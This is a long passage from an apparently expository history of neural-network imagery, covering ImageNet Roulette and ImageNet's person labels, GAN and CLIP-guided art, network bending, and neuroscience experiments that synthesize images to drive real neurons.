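White and Goh investigated what networks had learned about existing categories, while the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined the categories themselves. Crawford and Paglen made ImageNet Roulette, a web application that labelled people's photographs, with the developer Leif Ryge. It was part of the exhibition *Training Humans*, which opened at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan on 12 September 2019.

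According to Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI*, the application searched each uploaded photograph for faces. It passed any faces to a classifier trained only on ImageNet's categories of people, then drew a box around each face and added the classifier's label. If the application found no faces, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

The results soon filled Twitter, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*. Some were harmless, such as "newsreader" and "Batman", but Fortune (2019) reported that people with darker skin had received labels such as "convict" and "wrongdoer, offender". Julia Carrie Wong, a reporter for The Guardian, got racial slurs. Quoted by Nylon, Wong said she felt "kind of sad and unsettled" and warned other people of colour that the application might not be funny for them. The application's page, *ImageNet Roulette*, carried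 a warning that the application regularly returned racist, misogynistic and cruel results.

These words came from ImageNet. Crawford and Paglen found a woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac", a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure" and a "loser", and separate categories for assistant and associate professors. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that includes ImageNet's creators, explains how such labels got in. In 2009, the creators took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words begun in 1985, and removed those that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive. They searched the web for pictures of the rest and paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its noun. Workers can confirm that a picture shows a Burmese cat, but they can't tell from a photograph whether someone is a philanthropist.

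ImageNet Roulette was very effective at exposing this vocabulary, but it explained much less about how a network classifies an image. Visitors saw the output of a new classifier that the artists had commissioned, although Paglen's page about the work, *ImageNet Roulette*, describes it as letting the training set "speak for itself". The classifier had more than 2,500 possible labels, and one always ranked first, however badly it fitted. Someone labelled "convict" couldn't tell whether the network had responded to skin colour, facial expression, clothing or lighting.

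The results people shared suggest a racial pattern, but people are more likely to post a shocking label than a dull one. Measuring the pattern would require running the classifier on many comparable portraits and counting how often each group received criminal labels. Further experiments, such as changing the lighting or clothing in a portrait while keeping the face the same, would be needed to explain it.

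The offensive labels were also not used to train GoogLeNet or the classifiers behind White's tick. Those networks learned the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition, only three of which are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen made clear that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognize objects. Some coverage was less precise. BBC News' *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* described the application as matching a selfie to similar photographs and returning their most popular tag, which would be a dataset search, not a trained classifier. In *Frieze*, Gat (2019) concluded that machines are only as unbiased as their training sets. This conclusion leaves out the people who design and use the machines, and Yang and colleagues point out that a badly designed algorithm can do harm even with good data.

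### What ImageNet's maintainers removed

The maintainers were already working on the problem when the exhibition opened. Yang and colleagues date the start of their project to 1 September 2018. In January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the competition's categories, and in August they submitted a paper. Crawford and Paglen support this chronology in their essay, where they write that photographs of people began disappearing from ImageNet in January 2019. They also thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the maintainers, among those who helped them with feedback, research or conversation.

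The artwork therefore didn't start the clean-up, but it may have affected when the public heard about it. Yang and colleagues announced their plans on 17 September 2019, the week the application was spreading online, while their paper was still under review. Technology Networks credited the artwork with bringing more attention to the issue.

For the clean-up, 12 graduate students reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people and flagged 1,593 as unsafe. These included slurs, and also labels for religion or sexual orientation, which can offend when applied to the wrong person. Removing these categories eliminated 600,040 images and left 577,244.

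The maintainers also asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily the labels of 2,394 categories bring an image to mind. The median rating was only 2.36. Labels that are hard to picture tend to have stereotyped images. Most of the people in the images for "Bahamian", for example, were in a traditional costume that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. In the paper, Yang and colleagues recommended using just 158 categories of people to train classifiers.

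ImageNet (2021) announced that it had ultimately removed slightly more categories, 2,702 in all, or about 95% of those for people. The competition's 1,000 categories stayed the same, but many of their photographs include bystanders, so the team also made a version with blurred faces. Classifiers were only slightly less accurate with this version.

Crawford and Paglen took the application offline on 27 September 2019, after which it existed only as a gallery installation. They told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they applauded the ImageNet team for taking a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. In their essay, they argue that sorting pictures of people into categories is always political, whatever the labels are. They also warn that when a dataset disappears, researchers lose a way to trace the errors of systems already trained on it.

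### Consent in the gallery

Crawford and Paglen objected to ImageNet partly because its creators had collected people's photographs without their knowledge. Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, accused Crawford and Paglen of doing something similar. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) discloses that he co-created JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen had shown these photographs in Milan and at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant.

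The women had consented to the use of their pictures in non-commercial scientific research. The Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition qualified, but Lyons pointed to the tickets, the catalogue on sale and the link to a fashion brand. Visitors and press photographers also spread pictures of the faces online. Getty Images offered a photograph for sale that clearly showed one of the women, who was shocked when Lyons told her. Lyons took several days to get the photograph withdrawn.

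Crawford said in an interview that people who recognized themselves in the exhibition could have their picture removed. Lyons replied that consent means nothing unless it is given beforehand. His objection is strong because a woman who posed for researchers in Japan in 1996 had little reason to check whether a gallery in Milan was showing her picture.

Lyons also disputed the essay's claim that JAFFE was meant to help machine-learning systems recognize emotions. Lyons and two colleagues had made it to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions, and it became a training set only later, when a computer vision researcher proposed a collaboration. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, called the essay's reasoning a straw man argument. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that the women were acting. But they had set out to uncover the principles behind each dataset, and the paper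 distributed with JAFFE describes how its makers assembled and used it. Lyons's corrections don't affect the essay's findings about ImageNet's labels, which a review by ImageNet's maintainers supports.

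## Artists working with image generators, 2016–2022

White, Goh, Crawford and Paglen examined networks that label or score pictures. By then, other artists were working with networks that make pictures, mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. These artists could choose what a network learned from, and some later altered its activations while it was producing an image.

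### How a GAN learns to make pictures

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator, G, turns a code z, a list of random numbers, into a picture. The discriminator, D, is a classifier that receives both real photographs x and generated pictures G(z), and outputs the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts the two networks in opposite directions on one quantity:

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

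Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. If the discriminator gives real photographs 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, V falls to about −1.39. The generator never receives a photograph and learns only from the gradient, which indicates how to change its pictures so that the discriminator scores them higher.

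After training, anyone can make new pictures by choosing codes. A path through latent space from code A to code B is often a straight line:

z(t) = (1 − t)z_A + t·z_B

As t rises from 0 to 1, the generator draws a picture for each code along the way. Halfway, a good generator usually draws a third face, rather than the two transparent faces a cross-fade would show. Hertzmann (2019), in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, reports that Klingemann and another artist, Robbie Barrat, both made animations by following such paths. The website Ganbreeder let visitors mix the codes of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet.

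Researchers found that moving in some directions in latent space changes the generated image in consistent ways. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), moving along learned straight lines zoomed, shifted or recoloured the picture, though attempts to rotate objects in three dimensions fell short of the target. *GANSpace* (2020) describes using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Applying a direction only to the layers near the output changed style more than content.

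### Making the training pictures visible

A path through a generator's latent space can reach only images the generator can produce. In *The Past, Present, and Future of AI Art* (The Gradient, 2019), Offert gives the example of a GAN trained on van Gogh, which will produce variations on the paintings but never a picture that reflects on van Gogh's place in art history. Offert was unimpressed by the GAN portrait that the collective Obvious sold at Christie's for $432,500, and saw more promise in artists such as Helena Sarin, who assemble their own small datasets.

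Anna Ridler exhibited her own training dataset as an artwork. For *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), she photographed about 10,000 tulips and labelled the prints by hand. She then used the photographs as training data for *Mosaic Virus*, a video in which the price of bitcoin controls the appearance of generated tulips. Visitors can see from the wall of handwritten labels how much work a dataset takes and that a person decided what to call each flower, but they can't see how any one photograph or label affected the generated tulips.

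Memo Akten's *Learning to See*, begun in 2017, comes closer to an experiment. The installation turns a live camera picture into waves, flowers or fire. *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (2024) lists phone chargers, pens and fabric among the objects in front of the camera. To train the network, Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson (*Learning to See*, 2020) adapted pix2pix, a GAN that learns from pairs of pictures to turn one kind into another, so that the program makes each pair from a single picture. It takes a random crop of, for example, a photograph of the sea, turns a copy grey, shrinks it by a factor of 24 and enlarges it again. The network learns to reconstruct the original crop from this blurred copy. In the installation, the program blurs the camera picture in the same way, and the network fills in detail from whatever it was trained on.

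Akten and colleagues trained three of the networks on 5,000 to 10,000 images each, one on ocean waves, one on flowers and one on pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. The networks had the same design and differed only in their training images, but they produced radically different results from the same camera input. With the Hubble network, darkening the input produced distant galaxies, and brightening it produced clouds of gas.

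The installation by Akten and colleagues clearly demonstrates that training data matter, but its design made a large effect almost certain. Shrinking a picture by a factor of 24 in each direction reduces each block of 576 pixels, or 1,728 colour values, to a single brightness value, and the network must invent nearly everything else. Akten and colleagues acknowledge that the work amplifies bias as well as exposing it, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how strongly training data would affect a network that receives a full photograph. They also offer the work as a metaphor for how people see the world through their own experience, a separate idea that the installation doesn't test.

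For the series *(un)stable equilibrium*, the artist and researcher Terence Broad trained two image generators without any training pictures. *Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material* (Broad, 2024) describes how the two networks started from random weights and learned to imitate each other. Whatever appears in the images must come from the networks' design, their starting weights and the training procedure.

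### Why the pictures hold attention

Aaron Hertzmann, a researcher at Adobe, proposed that images are interesting when they combine realistic visual cues in unusual ways. A cue is any property that helps people recognize something, such as colour, texture or outline. An apple with the right shape and texture but blue skin gives conflicting cues, so people look longer to work out what it is. GANs suit this kind of art because they learn the cues of real photographs, and an artist can then disturb only some of them. A Ganbreeder picture may have convincing lighting and fur but show no identifiable animal.

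In a second paper, *Visual Indeterminacy in GAN Art* (2019), Hertzmann used the artist and researcher Robert Pepperell's term "visual indeterminacy" to describe pictures that look coherent at first but never resolve into a consistent scene.

Hertzmann's account explains why flawed generators appealed to artists and why that appeal could fade, since Hertzmann thinks interest wears off with novelty, as it did for DeepDream within a year or two. But the account is a hypothesis supported by examples, not measurements. A picture full of conflicting cues can also bore someone. Offert quotes the Guardian critic Jonathan Jones, who called Klingemann's *Circuit Training*, a work full of mutant faces, one of the most boring artworks Jones had ever experienced. In *Toward Quantifying Ambiguities in Artistic Images* (2020), Wang, Bylinskii and colleagues, including Hertzmann and Pepperell, set out to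 measure ambiguity using popular images from the website Artbreeder. To test Hertzmann's account, researchers would also need to vary the conflict between cues in otherwise similar pictures and record how long people look.

### Switching off the trees

Hertzmann guessed, based partly on a study of a generator's internals, that a generator first arranges a scene, then fills in objects and finally adds texture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a generator that draws churches among trees has channels that correspond to trees, and whether those channels cause the trees to appear.

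For the first question, they enlarged a channel's grid of activations to the size of the finished picture and marked the places where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate network labelled every pixel in the picture as tree, door, sky and so on. They then measured how well the two maps agreed:

IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

A perfect match scores 1. One channel in a generator of dining-room images scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and angle.

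Counting pixels over many pictures sometimes corrected labels that people had chosen from a few strong examples. Online workers called one living-room channel a "sofa" channel after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, however, the channel was often active on ceilings, and the automatic method labelled it "ceiling".

For the second question, Bau and colleagues forced sets of channels on and off and measured

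effect = average amount of tree with the channels on − average amount with them off

If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the channels on and 5% with them off, the effect is 25 percentage points. The researchers also adjusted for how common each object is and searched for the channels with the largest combined effect on each kind of object.

Depending on which 20 of 512 channels they switched off, researchers could remove most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. The researchers suspected that the generator had learned to treat chairs as a fixed part of a conference room. Turning on the channels associated with doors could add a door to a building, in a matching size and style, but never to the sky or a tree. In those places, later layers cancelled the change, and the researchers could not say how.

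The researchers also spent about ten minutes picking out 20 channels that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which channels were removed. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for pictures made with the random channels off. They tested pictures that strongly activated the faulty channels, so a typical picture would improve less.

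### Network bending

Artists had also been interfering with generators. For *Neural Glitch*, according to Broad, Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or swapped a network's trained weights, which made its flaws more visible. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson developed a more controllable method, which they call network bending (*Network Bending*, 2021). It leaves the weights alone and changes the activations as they pass from one layer to the next. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) traces the idea to circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesizers to get unexpected sounds.

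The survey *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021) gives a compact formula for a network with two layers:

u = σ(W₂ f(σ(W₁x + b₁), y) + b₂)

Here x is the input, the W's and b's are the trained weights and biases, and σ is the function each layer applies to its sums. The artist inserts f, with a setting y, between the layers. This function might multiply the activations by five, rotate their grid by 45 degrees or set them to zero. If f changes nothing, the network makes its usual picture.

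Hundreds of channels are too many to adjust one by one, so Broad and colleagues grouped those that tend to be active in the same places. In StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images, this reduced 512 channels in a layer to five groups. The method needs no labels, which makes it practical for artists with their own datasets. In a face generator, one group controlled the eyes. For the video *Disembodied gaze*, Broad switched off all the other groups in that layer, leaving well-formed eyes in a field of hair and skin. Artists have since applied network bending to diffusion models, including the video generators in *AttentionBender* (2026).

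Broad and colleagues also argued that researchers can't understand what a generator's channels do just by switching them off, because other channels can do the same work. In a network that generates images of churches, switching off one group of channels removed only a small roof behind some trees. Multiplying the same group by five removed the trees and revealed the building.

The argument is sound in principle. Suppose a generator draws a tree whenever the larger of two channels' activations exceeds 0.5, and both are at 1. Switching off either channel alone changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant even though either is enough to produce the tree. Channels that have a large effect when switched off probably matter, but a small effect is poor evidence that they don't. Bau and colleagues had partly allowed for this by testing sets of channels together and forcing them on as well as off.

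Multiplying a group's activations by five shows that the group can affect the trees, but not that it normally does, because the later layers may never have received such large activations during training. The church is also a single example that the researchers judged by eye. They could have amplified random groups of the same size and counted the remaining tree pixels, as Bau and colleagues did when they switched channels off. Without such a comparison, network bending is better at suggesting causes than at establishing them.

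### Steering a generator with words

On 5 January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures to match images with captions. CLIP converts a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, and the more similar the lists, the better the match. CLIP can't produce images itself, but within a day, according to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the scene that followed, Ryan Murdock, Klingemann and others had worked out how to use it to guide an image generator. Murdock soon released The Big Sleep, which combined CLIP with BigGAN and was named partly after DeepDream.

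In April, artists began using VQGAN, a newer generator, with CLIP. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, credit the idea to Katherine Crowson and thank Murdock for developing a very similar technique at the same time, while Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)* credits it to Murdock. The program adjusts the generator's code z to reduce

loss = d(CLIP(G(z)), CLIP(prompt)) + α × average of z²

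The first term is the distance between CLIP's numbers for the picture and its numbers for the user's text prompt. The second discourages large values in the code, because these left patches of unwanted texture. At each of 400 steps, the program tests many randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the picture and averages the results, for much the same reason that the Distill researchers shifted and rotated theirs. The procedure is close to activation maximization, with a sentence in place of a neuron, and Crowson and colleagues point out its similarity to DeepDream.

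Anyone who could type could now experiment, and by 2022 people had used the technique more than 10 million times on commercial websites. Crowson and colleagues noticed that users preferred rewording prompts to changing the program. In the best-known discovery, a user called jbustter on a forum run by the research group EleutherAI found that pictures looked more realistic when the prompt included "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to video game software. ML Berkeley suggests that CLIP had learned from many game images with that caption. This is plausible, but the before-and-after pictures show only that the words had an effect, not why.

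Prompt phrases from the online art community were specialist knowledge. In *Prompting AI Art* (2023), only one participant deliberately used one, "unreal engine". Another popular tip was to repeat a word for emphasis. Researchers tested this on a later type of generator in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022), and it often had no effect or an unintended one. Repeating "minimalist" removed background detail, but after five repetitions it also began to change the subject of the image.

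### Why the pictures spelled out the prompt

Pictures made with CLIP often contained the words of the prompt. A request for "peas" could produce green spheres and the letters P, E, A and S. Researchers already knew that taping a paper label reading "iPad" to an apple pushed CLIP's answer towards "iPad". *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) investigated whether CLIP confuses spelling with meaning or processes them separately.

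They first tested whether CLIP could match photographs with pictures of written words, using only the part of CLIP that handles images. It chose the right word for 15.6% of scene photographs and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, while guessing would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. CLIP therefore represents a picture of the word "playground" and a photograph of a playground in partly similar ways. But it could also read strings of random letters, which it can't have done by relying on meaning. Given a picture of one, it picked the matching string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words.

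The researchers then trained a matrix to keep the part of CLIP's numbers that describes objects and discard the part that describes spelling. Printing a random word or string on ImageNet photographs had reduced CLIP's accuracy from 57% to 33%. The matrix raised accuracy on the photographs with added text to 41%, but lowered it on the originals to 50%. Finally, they tested the matrix by generating pictures with VQGAN-CLIP from 1,000 real words and 1,000 nonsense strings. With spelling removed, the pictures still showed the subject but contained far less text.

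*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports the same effect with "peas" and "corn". After the researchers changed how CLIP encodes such words, the pictures contained meaningless letters instead. An oddity in the pictures had led to a claim about CLIP that researchers could test, and the artists' technique became one way to test it.

### Are generated pictures averages?

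ML Berkeley also considered seeing CLIP's pictures as a "statistical average of the internet", but preferred to think of CLIP as an alien brain. The artist Hito Steyerl's essay *Mean Images* (2023) centres on the claim that generated pictures are statistical averages.

A well-trained GAN produces samples, meaning individual cases that occur about as often as they do in the training data, rather than a literal average of that data. If a training set consists of one-pixel pictures, half black (0) and half white (1), the average is grey (0.5), which never occurs in the set. A GAN that always produced grey would do badly, because the discriminator could easily learn that grey pictures are fake. A well-trained GAN turns about half of its random codes into black pictures and half into white ones.

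Diffusion models, which had largely replaced GANs by the time of Steyerl's essay, do calculate averages while making a picture. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step the network estimates the clean picture, and training makes that estimate the average of all the pictures that could lie beneath the noise. In the example, the first estimate is grey. But the program moves only part of the way towards it, and as the noise decreases, the estimates shift towards either black or white, so the finished picture is one of the two. To make CLIP-guided pictures, the program searches for a close match to the prompt instead of drawing a typical sample.

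Steyerl's claim is more convincing as a claim about what is common. A generator that samples accurately will still show common things more often than rare ones, and many generators leave out rare things entirely. Artists and companies can also choose settings that trade variety for more typical pictures. Bau and colleagues couldn't remove the chairs from generated conference rooms, which suggests how hard it can be to make a generator depart from the norm. This version of the claim can also be tested, for example by generating thousands of bedrooms and comparing the share without a window to the share in the training photographs.

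## Synthesized images in brain and perception research, 2017–2023

Like Olah and colleagues with GoogLeNet, neuroscientists who study vision want to know which image makes a particular neuron fire most. Their problem is harder because they can't compute a gradient through a living brain, and an animal will look at only a few thousand pictures in a session. In 2019 several groups got around these limits by synthesizing images. Their experiments are the strongest candidate for a scientific contribution from the techniques behind DeepDream, because they tested the images on real neurons, which could have failed to respond.

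### A model of a mouse's visual cortex

Walker, Sinz and Tolias, with colleagues in Houston and Tübingen, described one such method in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They studied the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes, in five awake mice. The loop works as follows:

1. On the first day, the researchers showed each mouse 5,000 different greyscale photographs from ImageNet, for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons.
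2. Overnight, they trained a small neural network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. The network also took account of the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running.
3. They picked 150 neurons per mouse and used activation maximization on the network to make the image that should excite each one most.
4. On later days, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons.

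Since Hubel and Wiesel, neuroscientists have usually described V1 neurons as detectors of edges and bars. The standard ideal stimulus is a Gabor patch, a few soft stripes that fade out towards the sides. Many of the synthesized images instead had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes.

To test whether this extra detail mattered, the researchers compared each image with the neuron's linear receptive field. A linear model of a neuron multiplies every pixel of an image I by a weight, adds a constant b and passes the total through a simple function g:

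r = g(w · I + b)

If g rises steadily and all images have the same overall magnitude, the image that excites such a neuron most is a picture of its own weights. With two pixels and weights of 3 and 4, for example, the image (3, 4) gives a product of 25, while the image (5, 0) gives 15. A linear neuron's receptive field and its synthesized image should therefore look the same and excite it equally. Walker and colleagues matched the brightness and contrast of the two kinds of image and found that they did not. They made three further comparisons in one of the mice.

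| Synthesized image compared with | Neurons | Responded more to synthesized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to fit | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The pictures suggested that V1 neurons in mice prefer more complex features than stripes, and the neurons' responses supported this. However, the counts don't show how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose neurons that responded reliably and, among those, favoured the ones for which the network most outperformed a linear model. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review, describes the responses in such experiments as matching the predicted firing rates, but in the five mice the average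 correlation between the two was 0.68. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because a neuron's response to the same picture varies each time.

### Pictures made for monkeys

Two studies of macaque monkeys both came out on 2 May 2019, as Williams reported in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*. In one, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also began by building a model, using recordings from V4, an intermediate visual area, in three monkeys. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later study that reuses the recordings, reports that the monkeys saw 640 greyscale images of objects such as cars, faces and fruit on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers predicted the response at each recording site from activations inside AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They then synthesized patterns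 that should drive a chosen site strongly.

This is a demanding test of a model because the synthesized patterns look different from the pictures used to fit it. MIT's announcement, Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019), went much further, suggesting that the approach might one day help treat depression. That would require a good model of neurons involved in emotion, and researchers can't build one from V4 recordings.

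The other study, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), used no model of the neurons. The researchers searched the latent space of an image generator like the one Nguyen and colleagues had used to visualize artificial neurons. They recorded mainly from the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area with neurons that respond to faces and objects.

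Their program starts with 40 codes for random grey textures. A monkey looks at a fixed spot while each picture appears for a tenth of a second, and electrodes count the neuron's spikes. The program keeps the ten best codes and combines pairs of codes to make 30 new ones. Each new code takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other, and some of the numbers are then changed at random. A code whose picture scored two standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. The program repeats this for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

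The researchers ran 46 such experiments in six monkeys, and the response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly in 45. The average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across the monkeys. As a control, the researchers also showed a fixed set of reference pictures, including faces, places and line drawings. The average change for these was between −11 and 9 spikes per second, so the rise wasn't simply due to the neurons becoming more active during the session. The strongest responses to synthetic and reference pictures differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the synthetic pictures produced the stronger response.

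Some of the evolved pictures are easy to read things into. Those evolved for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a pinkish, rounded area with dark spots. Of 2,550 other pictures the researchers tested, five of the ten that excited the neuron most showed a monkey's head and torso. A picture evolved for another site looked something like a member of the animal-care staff in a protective mask and gown.

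Ponce and colleagues tested the evolved pictures instead of relying on these resemblances. They used AlexNet to find photographs that were similar to an evolved picture, moderately similar or very different, and showed them to the same neurons in the same session. The similar photographs produced stronger responses than the others, so the evolved pictures could predict a neuron's responses to photographs that had played no part in making them. In a seventh monkey, the researchers ran the procedure in V1, where they could measure each neuron's preferred orientation separately using stripes. The orientations in the evolved pictures correlated with those measurements at 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

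The program can still find only pictures the generator can make. Some of the evolved images shared a patch of the same shape in the same place, which the researchers recognized as a flaw of the generator. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes an experiment on the generator's influence, in which researchers evolved pictures for the same neuron with two generators at once, BigGAN and one of the older kind. They shuffled the pictures together so that changes in the monkey's attention would affect both sets equally. A feature that appears with both generators is less likely to be an artefact of either.

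Other researchers have extended the approach. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated the evolutionary method on artificial neurons, which allow far more trials than a monkey does. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) covers both the images that most excite neurons in V1 and V4 and those that least excite them. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* (2025) uses synthesized images to study human brains.

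### How much these experiments owe to DeepDream

Ponce and colleagues named their method XDREAM, for "EXtending DeepDream with Real-time Evolution for Activity Maximization in real neurons", and wrote of stimuli "dreamed of" by neurons. But they mention DeepDream mainly as a contrast, because it requires access to a network's weights and their method doesn't. They say a 2008 study by Yamane and colleagues, which had used a genetic algorithm to evolve shapes for monkey neurons, inspired their approach. The generator came from the computer scientists Dosovitskiy and Brox.

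Walker and colleagues don't cite DeepDream, and they took the word "inception" from Christopher Nolan's film. They cite Erhan and colleagues' 2009 report for the basic optimization. They also drew on earlier work to make the images clearer, citing *Feature Visualization* for weakening fine detail in the gradient and a blog post by Audun Øygard for a blur that fades as the image develops. They chose how much to weaken the fine detail by looking at the resulting images.

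The basic idea is older than this work. Walker and colleagues cite a 1974 method that automatically searched for a visual neuron's best stimulus, and a 1992 study that used a neural network to predict the responses of monkey neurons. Neuroscientists would probably have run these experiments without DeepDream, although they might have had to work out some of the image-making techniques themselves.

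In other studies, researchers used the name "DeepDream" loosely. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2019) describes its technique as "DeepDream-like" but cites Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier work on reconstructing images from a network. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* (2019) draws on DeepDream more directly. Its program for picturing artificial neurons was based on the code released by Google and Øygard.

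Neither Walker and colleagues nor Ponce and colleagues cite an artwork. Two years earlier, though, an experiment on human perception had used code written by an artist.

### The Hallucination Machine

Psychedelic drugs change what people see, but they also affect the rest of the brain and body, so it is hard to tell which effects come from the altered vision. In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) tried to produce the visual changes alone. Their system, the Hallucination Machine, ran DeepDream on every frame of panoramic video they had filmed on the University of Sussex campus and showed the result in a virtual reality headset.

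Running DeepDream separately on each frame makes the patterns flicker. To reduce this, the Sussex researchers extended DeepDream Animator, a program by Samim Winiger, one of the artists who took up Google's code in 2015. The program blends part of the previous frame's patterns into the next frame before running DeepDream again. The researchers added a measure of motion, so that moving areas inherited 90% of the earlier patterns and still areas 10%.

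In the first experiment, 12 people watched both the altered video and the original footage, then answered 17 questions about each. After correction for the number of questions, seven ratings differed significantly: intensity, patterns, imagery, arousal, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space. The difference was largest for patterns, averaging about four times the spread of the differences between participants. Results for seven other questions, including those on the sense of time, peacefulness and floating, were inconclusive.

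The researchers also compared the ratings with those of 15 people who had received psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, in an earlier study. They described the two experiences as broadly similar because the ratings did not differ significantly on any question after correction. This is weak evidence of similarity with so few participants. Their Bayesian analysis was inconclusive for every question they could compare except intensity, which was lower with the video.

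The second experiment tested whether the videos would distort people's sense of time, as drug users often report. The researchers asked 22 new participants, one of whom they later excluded, to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds while watching the videos. The type of video had no detectable effect on how long they held it, and the data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Participants' ratings of speed and duration didn't change either, though they felt less present in the altered scene. Strange visual imagery therefore doesn't seem to be enough to distort the sense of time, and the distortion that drug users report may depend on other effects of the drug.

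Unaltered footage is a good control for the headset and the campus, but not for the imagery DeepDream produces. A video with swirling colours or random distortions might also have seemed strange, vivid and full of patterns. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 review, argues that DeepDream's output is fundamentally different from "mere filter processing or artistic effects", because the patterns come from what a network has learned. The patterns do come from there, but the 2017 experiments can't show that this matters to viewers. *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2021), by another group, reported more irregular brain activity while people watched DeepDream videos.

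### High-low frequency detectors in mice

The Circuits articles describe a family of GoogLeNet neurons, called high-low frequency detectors, that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. If mouse brains contained neurons of the same kind, biologists could also learn something about vision from a discovery made partly by looking at pictures of an artificial network.

The evidence comes from the same group of laboratories as the inception loop. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Ding, Tran and colleagues synthesized 20 images for each neuron instead of one. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible, while each one produced at least 85% of the best image's response in the model. This requirement has the same purpose as the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*.

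For many neurons, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part and different pieces of a single texture in the other. The researchers called this bipartite invariance and tested it in living mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the prediction. In a smaller group of neurons, random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, even though the alterations were closer overall to the best image in pixel values than the varied images were. Images rebuilt from one fixed part and one texture part produced 86% of the response to the varied images, and images made entirely of texture produced 31%.

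The similarity to GoogLeNet is in the level of detail. For 77% of 1,200 neurons, the texture part had finer detail than the fixed part, and for about 5% it had coarser detail. The researchers then took pictures of birds, replaced the bird and the background with stripes, and used the model to find which of these pictures the neurons preferred. Almost all the neurons preferred pictures with a boundary. For 39%, the stripes on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine they were, and for another 38% they also differed in orientation.

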